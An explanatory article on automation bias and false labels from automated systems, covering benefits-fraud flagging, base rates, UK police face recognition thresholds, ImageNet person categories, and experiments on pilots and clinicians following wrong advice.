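# Automation bias and false labels applied to people by AI systems: the documented harms and whether they have been resolved

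## What do "false label" and "automation bias" mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information, even when the output is wrong. When the output concerns a person, the mistake can harm that person rather than the system's user. A false label is an untrue category, score or match that a system attaches to a person. Software now classifies benefit claimants, students, tenants, bank customers and passers-by, and it misclassifies some of them. The usual safeguard is human oversight, which lets a person check, change or stop an automated decision, but automation bias is one way this safeguard fails.

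### An invented case

A benefits office runs a program that compares the earnings claimants declare with the payroll records their employers file. One claimant changed jobs in March. Her old employer reported her departure late, so the records show two wages for April, and the program flags her for undeclared income. A caseworker with sixty files to clear that day opens hers. Her final payslip from the old job is four pages into the file, but the flag is at the top of the screen, and the caseworker clicks "confirm". The office stops her payments, demands £2,400 back and adds a penalty, and she falls behind on her rent.

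The program attached an untrue label, which is the system's error. The caseworker could have seen that the label was untrue but let it stand, which is the reviewer's error. The lost income, the debt and the arrears are the harm. These three do not always occur together. If the caseworker had read the payslip, the system's error would not have harmed the claimant. If the office had suspended her payments on the day of the flag, before anyone reviewed it, she would have been harmed without any error by a reviewer. If the payslip had never reached the file, even a careful caseworker would have confirmed the false label. Each failure also needs its own remedy, since better payroll data does not help a woman already in arrears and a refund does not make the next caseworker check the file more carefully.

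### How a system labels someone

Classification puts a person, or something the person made, into a category, as when a detector sorts a student's essay into "written by AI" or "written by a human". Scoring produces a number, such as a fraud risk from 0 to 100. Matching compares two records or two images to determine whether they belong to the same person. The invented office matches payroll entries to claimants, and face recognition matches a camera image to a photograph on a list. Face recognition uses a similarity score, the algorithm's measure of how alike two images are. People can easily misread a score of 0.94 as a 94% chance that both images show the same person.

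A flag is any output that singles out a person or item for review or action. If a system produces scores, someone has to choose a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more guilty people but also flags more innocent ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold avoids both flagging innocent people and missing guilty ones.

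How many of the flags are false depends heavily on the false positive rate and the base rate. The false positive rate is how often the system flags people to whom the label does not apply. The base rate is the share of everyone screened to whom the label does apply. Suppose the office screens 10,000 claimants, 100 of whom have hidden earnings, and the program flags 5% of the honest ones. It then wrongly flags 495 people. Even if it also catches all 100 who have hidden earnings, about five flags in six are false. A caseworker who knows only that the program wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants might conclude that a flagged claimant is 95% likely to be guilty, when the correct figure is about 17%.

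None of this requires machine learning. The office's program could follow a single written rule that flags any claimant who declares only one employer for a month in which two report wages. Even if the computer applies this rule correctly, it will mislabel everyone whose old employer files late. A learned model, which derives its own pattern from past cases, can have the same fault, and the claimant loses her payments in either case. The fault is easier to find in the written rule because an investigator can read it.

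Research on how people treat automated advice also covers systems that do not learn. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, including plain decision rules. In one of the largest British cases, a faulty Post Office accounting system that involved no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats this as a notable case of automation bias because users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them.

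### From the cockpit to the statute book

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines had automated more and more flight tasks, largely to reduce human error, and in the 1990s psychologists began to ask what new errors automation might cause. Skitka described two kinds in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of this research. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

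Confirming a false flag is a commission error, so commission errors account for most of the consequences of false labels. Omission errors contribute less visibly. If the screen shows no warning that the payroll data are out of date, and the caseworker therefore never considers the possibility, the caseworker has made an omission error that contributes to the wrong confirmation.

Researchers have since applied the concept outside aviation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, call it a critical challenge in healthcare, law and public administration. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation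 Bias in the AI Act*, trace the reference to the Commission's draft of April 2021 and believe it is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. The duty does not yet apply to many of the systems at issue, because the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

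Laux and Ruschemeier find the Act's definition convenient for lawyers but scientifically simplified. It doesn't mention contrary evidence, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes people over-relying on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". This addition matters because relying on a system that is usually right is often sensible, even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. Judging whether the reliance is excessive requires considering what the reviewer could have learned from other sources.

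Skitka's experiment had a clear standard for judging errors, because the experimenters told participants that the other instruments were always accurate and the automated aid was not. Offices and police stations rarely have such a standard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove in a given case, partly because nobody can say what the unbiased outcome of many oversight decisions would have been. Even when a label later turns out to be false, the reviewer's confirmation of it shows only that the check failed. The cause may have been automation bias, a missing document, or a manager's instruction to clear the queue.

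### Bias, complacency and what the reviewer knew

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, especially when other tasks compete for attention. It builds up over time, whereas automation bias shows in a particular decision. For example, a caseworker with sixty files to get through might stop opening attachments because the flags have always seemed fine. That caseworker is complacent even before a false flag arrives.

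In practice, automation bias is hard to separate from complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, in which attention plays a central role. They found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and they judged that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

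In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, users follow a system's cue without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the cue anyway. The invented caseworker, who never scrolled down to the payslip, shows the weak form. A caseworker who read the payslip and still clicked "confirm", assuming the computer had more information, would show the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues liken the weak form to complacency and associate it with negligence. Putting the payslip at the top of the screen might help the first caseworker but would do little for the second.

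### Two things that automation bias is not

In discussions of AI, "bias" more often refers to the system than to its user. A fraud model that flags immigrants more often than equally honest citizens has biased outputs, whatever reviewers do afterwards. *AI bias* (Poama and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) separates bias in AI, which arises from flawed data, programming choices or the algorithm's emergent behaviour, from bias towards AI, which lies in the human decision-maker. Automation bias is of the second kind, and it can occur even when the system is even-handed, because users can still accept its mistakes. The two kinds can also reinforce each other through selective adherence, the tendency to follow automated advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs about a person or group. A reviewer who expects immigrants to cheat will then correct the model's errors about citizens but not those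 about immigrants.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject sound automated advice. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies in which participants predicted real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Participants who had watched the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Formulas have done better than people in most of the forecasting tasks on which researchers have compared them, so an office that threw out its software and went back to hunches could well accuse more innocent people.

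*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives evidence that people can be less prone to automation bias without being more averse to AI advice. It compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public from an earlier survey. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. The two groups failed to switch on correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for cadets.

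The percentages are shares of all these trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. Where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model predicts that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets would follow it. The aversion figure probably overstates distrust, since it includes people who simply felt sure of their first answer. The cadets' better results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, but they do not refute it, because the experiment compared two existing groups, surveyed three years apart, and could not isolate the effect of the cadets' training.

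### When is a case resolved?

An agency can truthfully announce that it has dealt with a false label and leave most of the damage where it was. Four tests keep the different meanings of "resolved" apart, and a case has to pass all of them:

1. The organisation has removed the label from the person's record.
2. The person has received compensation for the harm.
3. The organisation has corrected the system or withdrawn it.
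4. Evidence shows that fewer people now receive the same false label.

Suppose the invented claimant appeals and a tribunal cancels her debt. The office deletes the flag and repays the £2,400, but nobody covers the late fees on her rent, and the next month the office applies the same rule to the same payroll data. Her case passes the first test, passes the second only in part and fails the third. Suppose instead that the office scraps the program after a public outcry but never reopens the old files. Several thousand people still have "undeclared income" against their names, where another agency may find it. Mixed results like these are likely because different bodies control the remedies. A tribunal can clear one claimant's name but usually cannot change the software, and the people who can change it do not decide who gets compensation.

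The fourth test is the hardest to pass because it requires a count of false labels, which can't be taken from the office's own statistics. When a caseworker wrongly confirms a flag, the office records it as a detected fraud, so if reviewers confirm everything, the program will appear never to make a mistake. Complaints are a poor substitute because some people pay without arguing and others never learn that a system flagged them. An independent check on a sample of flags, including confirmed ones, before and after the change would provide better evidence. It would also find the reviewer's errors, which the other three tests leave out. Even after the office clears the record, pays the claimant and replaces the program, the same caseworker may still have sixty files to get through by the end of the day.

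## How does an automated system put the wrong label on a person?

In the invented example, the benefits office flagged an honest claimant because her old employer filed its paperwork late. Many false labels begin like this, with an ordinary, unintended fault. Others come from deliberate choices that a system's owners would defend.

### Records that belong to someone else

An agency that compares two databases must first decide which entries describe the same person. A shared identity number makes this easy, but sometimes one database lacks the number or a clerk has mistyped it, so the program matches names and dates of birth instead, which different people can share. Suppose 2,000 women in a country are named Maria Silva, and their births are spread evenly over seventy years, or about 25,550 days. They form almost two million pairs, and about one pair in 25,550 shares a date of birth. About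 78 pairs therefore have the same name and date of birth, and a program that matches records on those fields alone can attribute one woman's wages, debts or convictions to the other.

Tightening the rule to also require the same address will make the program fail to join the records of people who have moved. Allowing misspellings will recover some genuine matches, but it will also join more records that belong to different people.

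Sometimes the records instead list one person under two identities. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US standards institute NIST, gives this as one cause of apparent false matches in a search of 12 million police mugshots. The algorithm correctly scores two photographs of the same person as very similar, but the test counts the match as an error because the records list the photographs under different identities.

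### Measuring the wrong thing

A benefits office needs to know whether a claimant hid income, but no database records that. The office instead compares payroll entries with the claimant's declaration and treats a mismatch as a proxy for hidden income. This works well enough for most people, but it fails when the mismatch has another cause, such as a mid-month job change, irregular shifts or an employer who files late. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a year's income evenly over fortnights, so its proxy failed for anyone with uneven earnings.

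Errors of this kind are systematic. If the program flags a seasonal worker this year, it will probably flag them again next year, because the same pattern of work produces the same mismatch. Collecting more payslips would not fix this, because they would help the office measure mismatches more precisely but would not show who had been dishonest.

A model can also learn a proxy that nobody chose. If its developers remove nationality from the data but leave in postcode, and people of one nationality live mostly in a few postcodes, the model can recover much of the information about nationality from the postcodes.

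### Learning from past suspicion

A model learns from past cases labelled with their outcomes, and in fraud or crime those labels usually come from investigators. Suppose two districts have 10,000 claimants each, and 100 people in each district hide earnings. Inspectors distrust the first district, so they open 4,000 randomly chosen files there and only 1,000 in the second. They find 40 cases in the first and 10 in the second. A model that treats everyone else as honest will learn that claimants in the first district are four times as likely to commit fraud, although the true rates are identical. If the office then uses the model to decide where to send inspectors, they will again find more fraud in the first district, and next year's data will seem to confirm the model.

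The office can correct this by simply dividing the number of cases found by the number of files opened, which gives 1% in both districts. That works only because the inspectors chose files at random and someone recorded which ones they opened. If they had followed tips from neighbours instead, their choice of files would reflect whom the neighbours suspected, and division would not correct that. A police model trained on arrests has the same problem, since an arrest records that an officer suspected someone, and courts acquit some of the people arrested.

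Reviewers' mistakes can also enter the training data. If the invented office later trains a model on its own files, the claimant whose flag the caseworker wrongly confirmed becomes an example of fraud, and the model will learn to flag people who have just changed jobs. Testing the model on the office's other files may not reveal the fault, because those files contain the same kind of wrong confirmations.

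### Setting the threshold

Even when the records and training data are accurate, lowering the threshold for flagging someone catches more culprits but also flags more innocent people. A low threshold suits the agency, while innocent people bear most of the harm. In *Humans and Automation*, an early survey of how people use and misuse automated aids, Parasuraman and Riley noted that false alarms often result from ignoring the base rate when setting this threshold. They worried mainly that operators would stop using aids that gave frequent false alarms.

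British police use face recognition software from the company Cognitec to search the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search it this way about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software lists the stored photographs that resemble it most. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used a smaller database of about 180,000 images. It included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

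With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 99.91% of searches for people who were in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, that figure fell to 91.9%, and no search for someone outside the database produced a candidate. At 0.8, searches for white people who were not in the database produced a wrong candidate 0.04% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The National Physical Laboratory points out that these errors put at risk the people whose photographs are in the database, rather than the person in the submitted picture, because anyone in the database can be listed as a candidate for a crime they had nothing to do with.

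Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the share of searches yielding a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The complaint was partly justified, because a higher threshold also discards correct matches, especially when the picture is poor. But the figures include both correct and false matches, so they don't show how much useful evidence the police lost. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. In November 2026 police inspectors were still reporting that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's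 *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian account.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Even small percentages like these can amount to many people when a system screens a large population. Suppose a national benefits agency screens 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% commit fraud. Its system catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the other claimants.

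A hypothetical system screens one million claimants, of whom 10,000 are fraudsters. It flags 9,000 of the fraudsters and 5% of the 990,000 honest claimants, which is 49,500 people. About 85% of the 58,500 people flagged are therefore innocent. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of true cases caught and f the false positive rate, the false share of all flags is f(1 − b) divided by f(1 − b) + sb. When b is small, even a low f can produce more false flags than true ones, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudsters.

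Catching more fraudsters barely reduces the share of flags that are false. Even if the system caught all 10,000, 83% of its flags would be false. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% helps far more, because it reduces the number of innocent people flagged from 49,500 to 9,900. If the agency did this by raising the threshold, and the system then caught only 70% of fraudsters, it would flag 7,000 of them, and about 59% of its flags would be false.

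If a reviewer clears a share r of the false flags, 49,500 × (1 − r) people remain falsely labelled. When r is 0.6, the reviewer clears 29,700 people and leaves 19,800 falsely labelled. The table is based on the generous assumption that the reviewer never clears a real fraudster.

| Share of false flags cleared (r) | False labels left | False share of all confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49,500 | 85% |
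| 0.6 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 4,950 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 495 | 5% |

If a reviewer catches six in every ten wrong flags, more than two thirds of the people the agency records as fraudsters would still be innocent. To cut that share to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99 wrong flags in every 100, and any tendency to side with the computer means catching fewer. The first pass through the flags alone would take one caseworker 975 working days at sixty files a day.

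A system's alerts can be mostly correct even when the base rate is low. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2024–25 they raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, or three in a million. These figures imply that the cameras scanned more than three million faces, so people on the watchlist were much rarer in the crowd than fraudsters are among the invented claimants, but nearly all the alerts were correct because the false positive rate was lower still.

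### Searching ten million faces

Searching a national database is likely to produce more false matches than searching a much shorter watchlist, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If police compare a camera image with 10 million photographs, using an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, the search should produce about ten wrong candidates. If the culprit is also in the database, the police might have eleven names, ten of which belong to people who merely look similar.

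NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the underlying model. If FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the number of photographs in the database, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. In the example, the chance is more than 99.99%. Lowering it to about 1% would require an algorithm that falsely matches only one in a billion pairs of different people.

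NIST states that the model has limits. Most search algorithms make N separate comparisons, but a significant minority adjust their scores so that database size doesn't affect false matches. The false match rate also varies with who is being compared. In Grother's results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, comparisons between two different men aged 20 to 35 produced a false match about once in 24,000 for eastern Europeans and about once in 1,550 for West Africans. A person's risk therefore depends on how many people of similar age, sex and origin the police search for, and on how often the algorithm falsely matches people in that group. Twins and siblings add more false matches, and twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022.

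The British test found no false candidates at a threshold of 0.9, but its database was about a hundredth the size of the real one. At 95% confidence, finding no errors in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.08%. If false matches grow in proportion to the number of photographs, that upper limit becomes roughly 8% of searches in a database of 19 million. The real rate may well be much lower, but the test can't rule out one that high.

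Many police searches, unlike those described so far, have no threshold. Grother describes a common setting in which the software returns a fixed number of candidates, eight in the example, "regardless of score". The first candidate scores 3.142 and the eighth only 0.016, but both are listed. A web search similarly returns its closest results even when no page answers the question. If the culprit has never been in custody, the software still ranks everyone who has and puts someone first. Every search for an absent person therefore gives a false alarm, so the algorithm's false alarm rate for these searches is 100% by design, and the only remaining protection is the human who reviews the list.

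The Home Office says that when the true match is in the database, the algorithm returns it in over 99% of searches. That figure does not cover searches where the true match is missing, and an officer looking at a list of candidates does not know whether the true match was in the database.

Poor pictures lead to more errors. Grother shows that comparing very small images, just 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between strangers. Turning the head away from the camera increases both false matches and missed matches. The photographs in the British test were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found officers submitting blurred images and images containing several faces. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

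### What a 93 percent match means

Police in Florida arrested an innocent man, Robert Dillon, after facial recognition software returned "a 93 percent similarity score" (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*). Each software maker scores similarity on its own scale, so the score does not mean there was a 93% chance that the software had found the right man.

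Face recognition algorithms score similarity on very different scales. Grother gives the scores of four algorithms for photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the company Idemia gave 6,803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An older algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, which was a failed match even though it is higher than Paravision's score. A score's meaning depends on how often photographs of two different people reach it. Fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach the Idemia or Paravision score, while one in 500 would reach the NEC score.

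The Florida system also runs Idemia algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the intended replacement for the British police software, using thresholds in the thousands. The "93 percent" was therefore probably a score converted for display. On the test images, any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 let through every correct match and no false ones. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches for people who were not in the database produced a wrong candidate. An officer who saw only a percentage could not tell whether a match scored above or below that range.

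The chance that a match shows the right person depends on how many people are searched, as well as on how often strangers reach a given score. Suppose one pair of strangers in a million scores 93 or more, as do 95% of pairs that show the same person, and the culprit is in the database half the time. In a database of 10 million, a search gives an average of ten false candidates at that level and 0.475 true ones, so a candidate picked from among them has about a 4.5% chance of being the culprit. If the same image is instead searched against photographs of the 1,000 employees who had keys to a burgled warehouse, with the same 50% chance that the culprit is among them, the average number of false candidates falls to 0.001, and a match at the same score is about 99.8% likely to be right.

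Other evidence also changes the probability that the match is correct. If the candidate lives 300 miles away and was at work that day, the probability falls, but the similarity score does not change. For some images, the score is little help. NIST (2019) reported that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so weak that true and false matches were indistinguishable. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, though Grother still lists very poor image quality among the remaining causes of error.

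### Categories that fit nobody

A face search has a right answer, but some systems sort people into categories that can't be determined from a photograph. The best-known example is historical and comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that was first presented in 2009 and helped start the modern boom in image recognition. Its makers took their categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words developed in the 1980s. They gathered pictures from search engines and paid online workers to confirm which pictures fitted each noun. The nouns included 2,832 kinds of person.

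*Excavating AI* (2019), an essay by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, describes the labels they found on photographs of people in the ImageNet dataset. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane was labelled "snob". The essay also lists categories such as "Bad Person", "Kleptomaniac" and "Drug Addict", alongside racist slurs. To show what such data could do, Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*. It looked for a face in any photograph a visitor uploaded and attached the closest label. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reported that some people got "woman" or "person", others got "microeconomist", and many got something racist. The model had to pick one of its labels even if none applied, a fault similar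 to that of a police search without a threshold.

ImageNet's makers were reviewing the same categories. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that they had twelve graduate students mark each of the 2,832 categories as safe or unsafe. The unsafe label covered slurs and categories that might offend when misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. The students marked 1,593 categories as unsafe, containing 600,040 images, and the team announced it would remove them all.

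That left 1,239 inoffensive categories, but Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 of them were visual. A picture can't show that someone is a philanthropist, for example. They recommended that developers train models on people using only those 158. About 94% of the original categories were therefore either unsafe or impossible to see, and cleaner data could not have fixed them. A worker who confirms "philanthropist" from a stranger's photograph is guessing, and a model trained on the result learns to reproduce the guesses.

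The direct harm from these labels was probably smaller than the publicity suggested. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. *ImageNet Roulette* was a demonstration, and its makers deliberately chose the worst part of the data. When The Art Newspaper (2019) reported the clean-up, Crawford and Paglen welcomed it but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problems. Deleting a category also doesn't change copies of the data that people have already downloaded, or models they have trained on it.

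Software that infers gender from faces usually offered only two answers, so it mislabelled every non-binary person, and it made many mistakes about everyone else. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Better training pictures could narrow that gap, but a face does not show how a person identifies. Yang and colleagues paid workers to record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in ImageNet so that users could balance the pictures. They acknowledged that the recorded gender might not be the person's own, and for ethical reasons they decided not to publish the individual annotations. Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020, saying that appearance does not show a person's gender, and in 2022 Microsoft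 announced that it would retire gender inference from its face-analysis service.

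## How often do people accept a wrong answer from an automated system?

Experiments have found rates of automation bias from 4% to 65%. The experiments differed in their participants, tasks and counting methods, and the counting method alone can change the rate severalfold.

### Counting switches and comparing groups

One method is to record a person's own answer, show the person wrong advice, and count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a caseworker judges 100 files alone and gets 80 right. A computer then gives wrong advice on 20 files, 16 of which the caseworker had judged correctly, and the caseworker switches to the wrong answer on four of those 16. The switching rate is 4% if it is calculated over all the files, 20% over the files with wrong advice, or 25% over the files with wrong advice that the caseworker had first judged correctly.

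When someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing advice, it shows that they gave up a right answer but doesn't prove that the advice caused the change, because people also change their minds unprompted. Researchers can measure how often that happens only by having people answer a second time without advice. The method may also understate how often people accept wrong advice, because someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, while a caseworker who opens a file because the computer flagged it has no earlier opinion to defend.

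The other common method is to randomly assign people to receive sound or faulty advice and compare the two groups' scores. Participants answer only once, which is closer to office work, but the gap between the groups combines the harm from faulty advice with the benefit of sound advice. Suppose people score 75% with no advice, 85% with sound advice and 65% with faulty advice. The advised groups differ by 20 points, but faulty advice lowered scores by only 10, and sound advice raised them by the other 10. Researchers need an unadvised group to separate the two effects.

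### Eighty students in a flight simulator

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an early experiment that included an unaided group. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not.

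According to Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. In a second experiment, with 144 students, the average number of wrong instructions followed was 3.25 out of six.

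The omission result is stronger evidence than the 65% figure because both groups faced the same events and only one had an aid. The 65% has no such comparison, since students without an aid had no instructions to follow. The aided students followed most of the wrong instructions, but "blind faith" is a poor description of their behavior, because they guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

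Students with the aid still did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they gave 83.03 correct responses against 71.85, a gain of about eleven. On the twelve events where it failed, they gave about six fewer correct responses than students without it. An airline that counted only total mistakes would keep the aid. A benefits office might keep its fraud software for the same reason, but a wrongly flagged claimant gains nothing from the cases the software got right.

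Professional pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

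### What doctors do with wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the medical evidence in 2012. They proposed measuring automation bias by "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician drops a correct judgement for erroneous advice from a system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the range of rates in their review as 6% to 11%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes one study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision in 6% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a pooled estimate that erroneous advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

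*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports a larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each image. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

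Dratsch and colleagues compared readers' accuracy after right suggestions with their accuracy after wrong ones, so the drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced readers would have graded half the images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions accounted for only 30 of the 60 percentage points. The experiment still shows that long experience only partly protected readers from wrong suggestions.

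*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a later study in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI software's marks and once without. On some scans, the software marked ordinary variations in the arteries, an error similar to falsely flagging a person. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the false marks. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the result for very experienced readers is encouraging but far from certain.

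Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model that made its own mistakes. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA sequencing.

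In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts switched from their own earlier answer to the model's side of the line. The model was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 include every image on which the model was right and so could not have misled the experts. If the model had been on the wrong side of the line for a quarter of the estimates (140), the experts would have followed it in 27% of those (38 out of 140).

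The 7% figure may also be too high. Judging cell counts by eye is imprecise, and an expert who estimates 22% one day might well estimate 28% two weeks later without any advice. The experts did not repeat the task unaided, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Like the flight students, the experts did better overall with the machine. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. A ten-second countdown did not make harmful reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4.

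### Would a wrong colleague have done the same damage?

The mammography readers always saw the computer's grade, but the AI advice was optional for the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). All 44 doctors were registered in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

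Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

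These averages cover all six cases, including the three unaltered ones. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among doctors who read the errors may have been larger than that.

Akhtar (2025) wrote in *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's public registration, that the researchers would interpret a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If the doctors had found the same errors in a textbook or a specialist's letter, their scores might have fallen just as far without automation bias being the cause.

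The trial can't show whether doctors were more easily misled because the advice came from a machine, since all the recommendations came from ChatGPT. Testing that would require another group to receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human specialist. If that group also lost 14 points, automation would have had no added effect. If it lost only 10, the other four points would be the added effect of automation. The trial would also need to compare sound advice under both names, since doctors might follow ChatGPT more readily whether it was right or wrong.

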